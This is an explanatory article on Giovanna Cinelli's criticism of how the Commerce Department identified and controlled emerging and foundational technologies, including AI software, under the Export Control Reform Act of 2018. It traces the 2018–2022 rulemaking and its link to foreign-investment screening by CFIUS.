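# Giovanna Cinelli on controlling emerging and foundational technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

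## The 2018 law and the technologies it told Commerce to control

Giovanna Cinelli is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the rules on what companies may sell or disclose to foreigners. She led the international trade and national security practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, sat on advisory committees at the State, Commerce and Defense departments at various times from 1992, and was a fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute. She joined the government in March 2025, according to *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, her official biography from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name). She worked first at Homeland Security and is now a deputy general counsel at the Department of War.

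The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the permanent statute behind US controls on exports with both civil and military uses. Section 1758 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Artificial intelligence was an obvious candidate. In *Assessing Export Controls and Foreign Investment Review*, Cinelli (2021) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Section 1758 process was slow and that Congress should not have made the screening of foreign investment depend on it.

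### How a dual-use control works

A dual-use item is a product, software or technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls such items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules predate ECRA. The previous statute expired in 2001, and presidents kept the system going under emergency powers (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). ECRA gave the system a statutory basis again, with no expiry date.

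An exporter starts by classifying the item under the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical parameters and gives each entry a five-character code. For example, in 3D006, a code that appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Emerging Technology Division*, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. The entry covers design software for chips with a particular kind of advanced transistor. Exporters can classify an item themselves, ask its manufacturer for the code, or request an official classification from BIS.

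An exporter needs more than the code to determine whether a sale requires a licence. Each entry also has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, which the exporter has to check against the destination. The exporter also has to check the buyer and the intended use, because either can trigger a licence requirement on its own.

If no entry describes the item, it falls into a residual class, EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item* explains that EAR99 items need no licence in most situations, though they may need one for a restricted buyer, use or destination. The class is very broad. Cinelli reviewed the classifications that the State Department published between 2010 and 2020, and found that about 84% put the item under Commerce's rules. Of those, about 26% were EAR99, including a master's thesis on avionics software for a liquid-fuelled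 rocket and a program that tracks aircraft, drones, birds and cars from sensor data. Companies typically ask State for a ruling when they suspect that an item might count as military, so this sample probably understates the share of EAR99 items overall, as Cinelli thinks it does.

When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. According to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS has nine days to act on the application or pass it to other agencies. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If an agency misses that deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disputes between agencies go up through three committees, and the appeal process is supposed to end within 90 days of the application's registration, unless someone takes the case to the President.

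Many controlled exports never go through this review because they fall under a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets certain conditions. Cinelli counted 17 exceptions in 2021. One of them, Strategic Trade Authorization, allows exports of certain listed items to low-risk countries if the foreign buyer signs a statement accepting the conditions. The exporter decides whether an exception fits and keeps the records, and no agency has to confirm the decision. Cinelli calls this pattern of broad controls followed by broad exemptions "catch and release".

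Under the EAR, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design drawing or the settings for a manufacturing process. Unlike goods, it can leave the country in an email, and it can count as an export without leaving at all. The legal definition of an export, reproduced in *Export* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Release*, letting a foreign colleague inspect the material counts as a release, and so does a conversation. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications, about 4% of all the applications it received. Fergusson and colleagues report that some 44% of the 1,320 were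 for Chinese nationals.

The controls also have a large exclusion for published information and the results of fundamental research, which generally need no authorisation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies*.

### Section 1758 from start to finish

Section 1758 grew out of an argument over the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), a separate bill to revise the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS is the group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. An early version of FIRRMA would have let it also review American companies' joint ventures abroad, in case they gave away know-how that no export list covered.

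According to Kevin Wolf and colleagues at the law firm Akin Gump (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018), a consensus then formed in Congress that the plan was both too broad and too narrow. Harmless ventures would need a review, while the same know-how could still leave the country through an ordinary sale. Congress gave the job to the export control system instead, because an export control applies however the technology changes hands. Both acts became law on 13 August 2018.

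BIS could already control new technologies on its own initiative, and since 2012 it had kept a temporary class for them. Section 1758 added a duty to look for them, with standards for doing so. The full text is in PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. The process runs as follows.

The President must set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by five other legal categories, which include munitions, nuclear equipment and much of the Commerce Control List. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies with a stake take part. They must draw on public information, classified intelligence, what CFIUS has learned from reviewing deals, and the advice of BIS's technical advisory committees. One of those committees is assigned to look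 five or ten years ahead.

The agencies must consider three factors: how far foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The statute doesn't weight these factors or set a threshold. A technology that foreign companies already sell can still be controlled. But Akin Gump points out that, according to ECRA's statement of policy, unilateral controls (those that one country imposes alone) are generally less effective for items widely available elsewhere. The firm reads the second factor as "a high bar" for any new unilateral control.

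The process must include public notice and comment, which gives companies their main chance to argue that a control is unnecessary or badly worded. Wolf and colleagues advised companies to provide brochures and specifications from foreign competitors, since claiming foreign availability without evidence would not help.

Commerce must then "establish appropriate controls" under the EAR. Before a general rule is ready, it can inform a particular company that it needs a licence. That lets BIS stop one worrying transfer without blacklisting the foreign partner or restricting the technology for everyone.

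Commerce chooses how strict to be, but it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia and Iran. However, Commerce may write exceptions into its rules, and the statute lists five kinds of transaction for which it need not require a licence. They include the sale of a finished item that the company generally offers to its customers, and contributions to industry standards bodies. According to Akin Gump, the list reflects Congress's view that the main concern was foreigners gaining the ability to make these things, and less their buying them.

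The State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where supplier countries agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. If the regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally. The control does not lapse automatically under this provision.

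### No definitions and no deadline

The section defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". It always uses the two words together, and its only tests for them are the two above, that a technology be essential to national security and not already fall in another category. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* adds that ECRA does not require BIS to define the terms or to treat the two groups differently. Commerce could have started by naming technologies, but in November 2018 it first issued an advance notice asking the public how to identify the emerging ones.

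The law also sets no deadline for identifying the technologies, though it does contain other time limits. Commerce must report to CFIUS and to congressional committees at least every 180 days, and the advisory committee should meet at least every 120 days. The three-year period for multilateral adoption starts only once State has made a proposal, and State has no deadline for making one. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the same commission that heard Cinelli, describes a duty to propose within the following year, but the statute has no such limit. Congress did set a firm date in the preceding section, which required a plan to help small exporters "not later than 120 days after August 13, 2018" (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*).

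Strictly, the section requires a process to identify the technologies, and controls on those identified, but not a list. Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", largely because it had not finished its lists of emerging and foundational technologies. That is a reasonable reading of what Congress wanted, since the section uses the word "shall" and reports every six months would make little sense if nobody expected progress. But the law set no deadline for a list, so Commerce had not missed one.

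### Why foreign investment depended on it

FIRRMA gave CFIUS a definition of "critical technologies" that depends partly on Section 1758. The current wording, in the eCFR's *Critical technologies*, covers emerging and foundational technologies "controlled under section 1758", but not those that officials are only discussing.

If a technology has this label, CFIUS can review certain minority investments in any company that makes it, as well as takeovers, and some investors must notify CFIUS before they complete the deal. Before FIRRMA, notification was always voluntary.

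The Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) sets the test for compulsory notification, which replaced an earlier test based on industry codes. The parties must file if the American company would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor, or to anyone who holds 25% or more of the voting interest in the investor. Most licence exceptions do not affect whether the parties must file, but three do, including one part of Strategic Trade Authorization.

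The unfinished export process also left a gap in investment screening. Rafaelof cites research from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. She argues that clear definitions would probably have made it compulsory to notify CFIUS of some of those deals. The number is hard to estimate because the total covers all foreign investment, not only the risky kind. CFIUS could still intervene in other ways, and in May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors. Without compulsory notification, however, CFIUS had to find more of the deals itself, and Cinelli pointed out that some investments might fall outside its jurisdiction until the technology counted as critical.

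### One product, before and after

A hypothetical small company in Colorado sells insurers and mapmakers a program for training neural networks to pick out vehicles in satellite images. No entry on the Commerce Control List describes the program, so it is EAR99. The company can sell it to a mapping firm in Shanghai without a licence, as long as neither the buyer nor the use is restricted. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can read the source code in the Colorado office. A Chinese fund can buy 10% of the company and take a board seat, and the program gives it no reason to notify CFIUS.

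Now suppose the agencies identify this kind of software under Section 1758. Commerce publishes a draft entry, and the company replies with a French competitor's catalogue. Commerce adds the entry to the list anyway. The wording matters a good deal, because "software for analysing images" would cover far more than "software specially designed for training neural networks on satellite images".

The sale to Shanghai now needs a licence, unless Commerce has chosen to exempt finished products and control only the source code and training methods. A sale to Germany may need one too, depending on the level of control, but a licence exception might well cover it. The company must obtain a deemed-export licence before the engineer in Colorado can open the source code again.

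The Chinese fund must notify CFIUS before it completes its investment. A German company in which a Chinese citizen holds 25% of the voting shares must do the same before it buys the business. The duty does not apply to a deal signed before the new entry took effect, because Treasury's rule is based on which technologies were critical on the date of the binding agreement. If the company publishes its source code for anyone to download, that code is generally no longer subject to the EAR, and the engineer can read it without a licence.

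Meanwhile, the State Department would propose the entry at Wassenaar. Something close to this began in January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery in its temporary class. BIS renewed the control twice before it expired in January 2023. According to BIS, the United States sought agreement at Wassenaar but did not get it.

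## Commerce's search for definitions, 2018 to 2022

Commerce first sought to define "emerging". On 19 November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments that an agency issues before it drafts a rule. The notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

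In it, BIS asked the public seven questions. It asked how to define emerging technology, what criteria would identify the technologies that matter to national security, and what sources to use to find them. It also asked whether it had overlooked any general categories, how far the technologies had developed in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American leadership. Finally, it asked for any other approaches, including a test based on a technology's maturity.

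BIS said it did not want to extend its rules to fundamental research or change existing entries on the Commerce Control List. It left foundational technologies for a separate notice, but asked whether it should treat them separately from emerging technologies.

### The AI entry

BIS listed 14 categories in which it was looking for technologies to control, including biotechnology, quantum computing, hypersonics and 3D printing. It gave examples under most of them, 45 in all by Rafaelof's count. AI and machine learning had 11, more than any other category. Five were general methods: deep learning with neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, expert systems, and planning (including programs that play games). Four concerned images (computer vision), speech, written language, and faked audio or video such as cloned voices. The other two were AI chips and AI cloud services.

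Apart from the chips and the cloud services, this is close to the table of contents of an AI textbook.

BIS called the categories "representative" and said it was looking for specific technologies within them. It was not proposing to control everything the categories covered. A company that made translation software, for example, had no new duties under the notice, but couldn't tell from it whether a licence requirement was coming.

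BIS extended the deadline for public comments from 19 December 2018 to 10 January 2019 (Trade Practitioner (2018), *Commerce Extends Deadline for Public Comments to Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*). The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady expected the job to be "daunting" because nobody yet understood the technologies and their military uses well enough (Abdelhady (2018), *Emerging Technologies Export Controls*).

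Drafting was also a problem, because a term like "computer vision" names a whole field. The field includes software that unlocks a phone by recognising a face, software that inspects bottles on a production line and software that guides a missile. An entry that said only "computer vision" would cover all three. A workable entry needs technical parameters, which are properties an exporter can look up or test, such as the speed of a chip or the specific functions a program performs.

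Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS from 2010 to 2017, argued in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that precise definitions were a legal requirement as well as a practical one. He said Commerce can't simply forbid the export of AI technology to China, because unless the regulation specifies applications and technical parameters, exporters don't know what they may send and a jury can't tell whether someone broke the law. He cited the Supreme Court's rulings against vague laws.

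A good definition of "emerging" would not have solved this. Sam Weiss Evans (2019), a researcher who had studied dual-use controls for over a decade, distinguished three tasks in his comment to BIS, *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*: noticing that a technology might be dangerous, deciding whether an export control is the right tool, and writing the text of the control. He advised BIS to start with the capability that worried it and then look for the technologies that provide it. He also expected early controls to describe a technology in general terms, because the parameters would not be known yet, so he wanted each control to have an expiry date.

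### What the commenters asked for

BIS received 246 comments, according to Rafaelof. Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson of Covington & Burling, one of whom had formerly run export administration at Commerce, surveyed the more than 230 that were public by then. Their paper, *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, found that many companies wanted BIS to leave mature technologies out. Amazon told BIS that five of the agency's categories, including AI, were "ubiquitous" products of decades of development. Genentech made the same point about biotechnology. BSA, a software trade group, argued that software was not an emerging technology at all, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Urges DoC to Adopt Narrow Tech Export Controls*.

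Others focused on the word "essential". The carmakers' association and United Technologies wanted controls only on technology required for "specific and identifiable" weapons, intelligence tools and the like. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, described AI as a "general purpose" technology with potential uses in nearly every part of the economy, which suggests that test would be hard to apply.

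Many commenters also asked BIS not to act alone. The National Foreign Trade Council suggested that BIS ask companies which foreign competitors could "step in and fill the gap" if an American supplier had to withdraw. Tesla and the Council both wanted a formal review with the countries in the multilateral regimes.

AI companies were particularly worried about staff. Facebook said that AI research is "inherently international", and Google asked for an exemption from the deemed-export rule, which it saw as an obstacle to hiring. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the National Venture Capital Association had the same concern about start-ups. Microsoft proposed that BIS restrict specific uses and users, so that companies could keep sharing research internally.

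Not everyone opposed new controls. IBM had called for them on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, according to AIP. On the last day for comments, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology filed one about AI. CSET (2019) cited a projection that AI would add at least $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but warned of substantial security risks if democratic nations lost their lead.

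Most of the companies unsurprisingly preferred a narrow rule, since they would have borne the costs of a broad one. BIS still had to take their arguments seriously, because Section 1758 requires it to consider foreign development and the effect on American research. But if it had followed all of their advice, very little AI would have been left to control. Techniques too new to have settled uses were hard to describe, and Amazon considered those familiar enough to describe precisely to be no longer emerging.

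Evans also favored defining few technologies, because multilateral controls take so long to adopt. He estimated that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it. Wassenaar takes at least a year to change its lists, and the United States then took 8.5 months on average to adopt the changes. So he advised BIS to define only technologies certain to be exclusive to the United States for that whole period. Few areas of AI could have met that standard, because so much of the research is public.

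Hirschhorn doubted that the exercise would produce anything new. He thought Congress might have asked for "something approaching a null set", because it was too early to control an emerging technology before it had specific applications and too late to control a foundational one that many countries already sold. His example was older microprocessors, which China wanted in large volumes for consumer goods and could buy elsewhere. For decades the government had watched new technologies and controlled them when their military uses became concrete, and he thought that, on a careful reading of ECRA, it was supposed to keep doing so.

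Hirschhorn was defending a system he had run, but events over the next two years mostly supported his argument on AI. His argument is weaker on foreign investment, because officially identifying a technology under Section 1758 had consequences for CFIUS that simply monitoring it did not.

### Cinelli's complaint in November 2019

Lichtenbaum and his colleagues had expected a proposed rule around the end of summer 2019, but it didn't come. In November, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask why the work was taking so long.

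Cinelli also complained that month, in an article for Corporate Counsel, a Law.com publication. Morgan Lewis' *US Commerce Department Lags Other Agencies in CFIUS Draft Rulemaking, Lawyers Say* (2019), her firm's summary of the article, quotes her as saying that an "enormous amount" of technology companies and activities were beyond CFIUS's reach. She blamed Commerce, which she said had "not yet moved with any speed" to define emerging and foundational technologies.

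This was accurate for minority investments but not for takeovers, which CFIUS could already review regardless of the company's technology. At the time, a Treasury pilot programme required some investors in 27 industries to notify CFIUS, and Rafaelof reports that it captured 114 transactions between October 2018 and February 2020. An AI developer whose software was EAR99 would generally have been outside the programme. Cinelli didn't say how many such companies there were, so "enormous" is hard to check.

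She does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2018 notice. The earliest entry in the National Security Institute's *Giovanna Cinelli In The News*, a list of her articles and press appearances, is the November 2019 article, and the next is from February 2021. The list doesn't cover submissions to agencies, so she may have helped a client with one. Her known criticism from these years is about speed and its effect on CFIUS, and she had not yet said publicly how Commerce should define the technologies.

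### The first controls, in 2020

On 6 January 2020 BIS finally controlled a piece of AI software. The entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) shows how much detail it takes to get from "computer vision" to something an exporter can check. It covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of data points with coordinates). The software must also do all of the following:

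- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect positive and negative examples
- adjust the positive examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on both kinds of example
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

An exporter can check these conditions one at a time. But the entry covers only programs that meet all of them, so it would not cover one that achieved the same result without standardising rotation. Because the entry is so precise, a developer could probably design around it.

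Within its narrow scope the control was strict. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, even for close allies such as Britain and Japan. The only licence exception was for certain shipments to or by the US government. This was the reverse of what Cinelli calls "catch and release", because BIS controlled very little and let almost none of it be exported without a licence.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this was the first control under Section 1758. Ropes & Gray's *Key Takeaways from the First Unilateral Controls* (2020) treats it as BIS's first step in establishing new controls under ECRA, with similar rules to follow within months. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) finds no direct tie to the emerging-technologies effort.

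Hogan Lovells had the better reading. BIS cited ECRA as its general authority, as it would for any rule by then, and never mentioned Section 1758. It used the temporary class it had created in 2012, which has its own test. An item qualifies if it may give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or if foreign policy justifies control. Rafaelof also notes that BIS never linked the rule to its emerging-technologies list. So BIS controlled the only AI software it singled out in this period under a power it had before Congress acted, much as Hirschhorn would have predicted.

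Ropes & Gray were still right that the rule widened CFIUS's reach. The definition of critical technologies includes items controlled for regional stability, the reason BIS gave for this rule, even if they are not controlled under Section 1758.

In June 2020 BIS added controls on 24 items that it called emerging technologies. The items were connected with chemical and biological weapons and included pathogens, toxins and equipment. Rafaelof calls these controls the first set, although Hirschhorn had already referred to an earlier set that was also multilateral. The June controls came out of talks in the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate controls on chemical and biological items, and Rafaelof found no direct connection between them and the 14 categories in the 2018 notice. In November 2020, two years after the notice, BIS proposed a control that did follow from it, on software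 related to gene editing.

Controls on chemistry and biology moved faster than controls on AI, probably because a control list can name a chemical or a virus, and an exporter knows whether a shipment contains it. The Australia Group also gave BIS a text that other countries had already accepted.

### Foundational technologies and the staff report

BIS published its notice on foundational technologies on 27 August 2020 and asked for comments by 26 October, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2020). This time it suggested no list of technologies, but would look at items that were EAR99 or controlled only for a few lesser reasons, such as anti-terrorism and crime control, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies*. BIS described foundational technologies as ones that might warrant stricter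 controls if an application of them threatened national security. This description is nearly circular, because the definition was supposed to help decide which items warrant stricter controls. BIS received 54 comments, less than a quarter of the number in 2018.

Rafaelof's June 2021 staff report, *Unfinished Business*, found that BIS had published nothing further on foundational technologies. She wrote that the reasons for the delay "remain somewhat unclear", but her account contains some likely ones. The advisory committee meant to look five to ten years ahead first met under its new mandate in May 2020, about 18 months after the notice on emerging technologies, and had met only twice since. BIS had asked Congress for five more positions for the work, citing a need for technical skills. It also had not explained how it would use the comments or what method it was following. She thought a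 clear method would be useful even without a finished list, and Evans had asked for a public method in 2019.

Meanwhile BIS was making more use of the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. By June 2021, for example, it had put several surveillance companies on the Entity List. It had no control list entry for the newer face recognition software, although it had included "faceprint" technology in its 2018 notice and asked for comments on surveillance systems in July 2020. Listing companies avoids the problem of defining a technology, because an exporter only has to check the buyer's name. Rafaelof preferred a control on the technology itself, which would also reach buyers that BIS had not yet identified. She suggested that Congress ask whether Commerce was the right department to run export controls.

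In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended controls on certain uses of high-end AI chips, which Rafaelof notes commenters had suggested in 2018. Chips have measurable specifications, and BIS built its main AI-related controls around them in October 2022.

How much the delay hurt CFIUS is less certain than Cinelli and Rafaelof suggested. Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *BIS's ECRA Delay Not Significantly Hampering CFIUS Efforts, Lawyers Say* (2021) said that the committee was still catching deals that companies had not reported to it, especially in semiconductors. They spoke in September, the same month Commerce defended its pace at a commission hearing. By then CFIUS had expanded powers that it lacked when Cinelli spoke in 2019, so their comments don't show that she was wrong at the time. The committee's success with semiconductors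 is also weak evidence that it was catching deals involving AI start-ups, whose software was much less likely to be on a control list.

### Dropping the distinction

In May 2022 BIS announced that it would stop trying to distinguish emerging from foundational technologies. The announcement was part of a proposal to control four marine toxins, which Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* calls "otherwise routine". BIS would instead call everything identified through the process a "Section 1758 technology".

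The toxins illustrated the difficulty. They occur in nature, so they are hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to synthesise and purify. A technology can also be an improvement to one company's existing product while competitors are still developing it. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that sorting technologies into the two groups had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". It added that the change would not affect CFIUS, because a technology identified under Section 1758 counts as critical whichever group it belongs to.

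This admission supports Cinelli's complaint about speed, but it fits less well with her explanation that companies were out of CFIUS's reach because Commerce had not defined the two terms. BIS pointed out that it had published numerous rules adding technologies to the control list under Section 1758 without defining either term. CFIUS needed more entries on the list. For AI, adding them still required finding technical parameters, and the new label did not make those easier to write.

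## Cinelli's criticism of the process and her advice to Congress, 2021 and 2022

In 2019 Cinelli had complained mainly that Commerce was slow. She still thought so when she testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 8 September 2021, but she also argued that Congress had tied investment screening to an unsuitable process. She spoke for herself, not her firm.

The transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021) includes replies from people who had built or run the system. Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, testified just before Cinelli. Her panel included Kevin Wolf of Akin Gump, who was assistant secretary for export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, and David Hanke, who was the main Senate staff author of FIRRMA and a fellow at Cinelli's institute.

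### Reactive laws and exports that nobody sees

Cinelli began with the premise that Congress and presidents change these laws only after circumstances have changed. President Ford set up reviews of foreign investment by executive order in 1975. Congress strengthened them in 1988, after Japanese investors began buying American semiconductor companies. It revised them in 2007, after a Dubai company invested in the management of several US ports, and again in 2018 because of Chinese investment in semiconductors. She thought these changes dealt with existing problems but did little to prevent future ones.

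Section 1758 was meant to be preventive, but Pelter explained that this was hard because, while research is still theoretical, officials can't tell which results will be viable, let alone essential to national security. The agencies that fund the research might know more, but they often have little to do with export controls.

Cinelli traced "catch and release" to the 1990s. The government had previously tried to deny or delay foreign buyers' access to technology. It then switched to a policy of "run faster", which allowed more exports on the assumption that American companies would stay several generations ahead. Companies wanted access to the Chinese market, and industry was replacing the government as the main source of research. Commerce added licence exceptions and changed the technical thresholds on its control list, so more items fell into EAR99.

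Commissioner Michael Wessel asked whether companies could easily interpret their way out of the rules. Cinelli replied that any "catch and release" system gives them room to do so. For example, a product can legally fall outside the EAR if its American content is below a certain threshold, and the company is allowed to calculate that content itself.

She was mainly concerned that officials can't see the results. The government learns of most transfers only if it asks, and software and technology usually don't go through customs. She thought that without this information, officials would write rules that were too broad or too narrow.

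Cinelli said that the more successful laws had rested on visibility, accountability and oversight. She used accountability to mean that a company should be able to find out who made a decision, what standard they applied and how to challenge it. She quoted Judge Easterbrook, who in a 2009 criminal case described secret designations by unnamed officials as "the sort of tactic usually associated with totalitarian regimes". She saw oversight as mainly a job for Congress, which needed the agencies to show it how the laws were working.

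### The classifications and the tantalum plate

Her main evidence was the State Department's classifications from 2010 to 2020, of which roughly 22% were for EAR99 items. That figure covers the whole period, so it alone doesn't show that the EAR99 share was growing, as we would expect from her history. It is also a share of rulings, not shipments. The 84% of items that fell under Commerce can't necessarily be exported freely, since Commerce's rules also cover less sensitive military items.

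Cinelli was right that officials cannot tell from the label EAR99 what an item can do or whether it has a military use. But some of her examples hardly seem worth a licence officer's time, such as a tool that turns security scan results into an Excel workbook and a program that lets hobbyists design a rocket and simulate its flight. A tablet computer for a portable system that neutralises chemical agents is a better example, because officials might want to know about it.

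Her most detailed example was a plate of 99.95% pure tantalum. The export agencies classified it as EAR99, with input from the Defense Department. Yet tantalum was on the government's list of critical minerals, and the Defense Department considered the supply important. Cinelli saw a conflict between export decisions and other national security laws, and even within the Defense Department.

This conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the critical minerals list is largely about whether the United States can get enough of a material, while an export control is mainly about what a foreign buyer could do with it. A metal can be scarce in the United States without giving a foreign army any particular advantage. Another of Cinelli's premises was that agencies applying different laws will sometimes reach inconsistent decisions about national security, and that the government needs this flexibility.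 The plate is a good example of that premise, but weak evidence that the EAR99 classification was wrong.

### Four objections to the link with ECRA

Cinelli had four objections to using ECRA to decide which emerging and foundational technologies CFIUS could treat as critical.

Cinelli said that because ECRA is the statute behind the EAR, the link rests on the assumption that these technologies belong under the EAR. Some might fit better under the rules of the State or Energy departments, the Food and Drug Administration or the Drug Enforcement Administration. She also said the process had no published timeline and no statutory procedure for urgent cases.

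She was right about the timeline, but Commerce could act quickly. It could notify individual companies, or it could use the temporary class, 0Y521, which Wolf said he had created in 2012 in case BIS had missed something. He said the Defense Department had received every such control it asked him for. The class could also widen CFIUS's reach, as it had with the geospatial software.

Cinelli suggested at the hearing that BIS use this class for emerging technologies whose applications were still unclear. In a footnote to her written testimony, she asked how many items BIS had put there, how many of them were "emerging" and where they had ended up. These are good questions, because BIS had this power but seems to have used it very little for AI.

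In December 2019 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on controls on six emerging technologies. BIS added them to its list in October 2020, almost ten months later. Cinelli pointed out that they were not critical technologies until BIS listed them, so CFIUS might have had no power before then to review a foreign investment in a company that made them. Hanke estimated that the whole process took two to three years and called it "a major policy mistake" to let Wassenaar help determine what CFIUS could review.

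She exaggerated when she said that technologies are open to "practically unlimited transfers" during such negotiations. Wolf noted that exporters need a licence even for unlisted technology if they know it will be used for purposes such as chemical weapons or missiles. Cinelli replied that this requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and therefore on how carefully it checks.

Pelter defended the multilateral approach. He said BIS had added 37 emerging technologies to its list since 2019, 36 of them through multilateral regimes. The other was the geospatial software, which he counted as work under ECRA. He argued that if the United States acts alone, foreign competitors fill the orders and American companies lose the income that pays for research. His example was satellites, which the United States began to treat as military items in 1999 while other countries did not. The American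 share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.

Pelter also denied that Commerce was being slow on purpose, a denial Law360 reported in *Commerce Official Defends Slow Pace Of Tech Control Rules*. But when Commissioner Derek Scissors asked how Congress should measure progress, and whether BIS should have reached 70 technologies by then, Pelter said there was no specific number. He wouldn't say when BIS would act on foundational technologies.

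The satellite example is a fair warning about strict export controls, though other factors may have contributed to the fall. It doesn't refute Cinelli's point about investment, because CFIUS could review a Chinese stake in an AI start-up without stopping the start-up from selling anything abroad. CFIUS had to wait for an export control only because the two laws were linked.

A company that exports a product still controls its design, production and future development. A foreign buyer that acquires the company gains control of all three. Cinelli therefore argued that exporting a product to a country might be harmless even if selling its producer to a company from that country would not be. Hanke applied the same reasoning to minority investors, who might learn about research plans, meet important staff and suppliers, and influence what the company does next.

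Wolf had supported the link, arguing that if a technology is sensitive enough that an investor must notify CFIUS, the company shouldn't be free to sell it or give it away when no investment is involved. He thought the principle was sound and blamed the delay on a lack of money and of a clear goal.

Wolf's argument works well for compulsory notification. It makes little sense to force a fund to report a 10% stake if the company can email it the source code. The argument works less well for deciding which deals CFIUS may review, because a review doesn't prohibit anything by itself. "Machine learning" is much too vague for an export control, but it might be good enough for choosing deals to examine. Hanke made a similar argument for broad categories. The drawback, as Wolf warned, is that investors who can't tell whether the rules cover them may go elsewhere.

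The 2018 defence act that contained ECRA and FIRRMA also let the Secretary of Defense keep a list of critical technologies and use it to inform decisions on exports and foreign investment. Cinelli asked whether the link was stopping Defense and other agencies from using such powers that they already had.

The commission's vice chairman, Robin Cleveland, had worked on CFIUS cases and wasn't convinced. She asked what prevented Defense from raising a worrying deal. Cinelli conceded that nothing did as such, but said that Treasury would have to send the inquiry to the company, and wondered what would happen if Treasury disagreed. Wolf said that in seven years and about a thousand cases, Treasury had never refused a Defense request to ask about a deal.

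But Wolf had left government before FIRRMA, and a request from the Defense Department could not give CFIUS jurisdiction it lacked under the new law. Hanke warned that even a state-owned Chinese company could buy a minority stake in a leading American machine-learning firm without a review if no export control covered the firm's technology.

### Her recommendations

Cinelli advised Congress to "disentangle" FIRRMA from ECRA. Commerce would keep its power to identify technologies, but other members of CFIUS could identify them too. If Congress wanted to keep the two laws linked, she suggested letting those members formally designate technologies for CFIUS purposes. The two versions would have been very similar in practice. When Scissors asked who should identify the technologies, she named the Defense Department, the military services, the intelligence services and the State Department.

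This was close to the version of FIRRMA that the Senate passed in June 2018. According to Hanke, that version let CFIUS decide as a committee which further technologies were essential to national security. House negotiators removed the power after late lobbying by companies that wanted to expand in China. Hanke wanted a similar power restored.

A decision by the whole committee would probably be better than separate designations by its members, because several agencies could easily produce overlapping lists, and companies would have to follow all of them. Cinelli didn't say what standard an agency would apply or how a company could challenge a designation, although she had criticised designations made without a standard or a way to challenge them.

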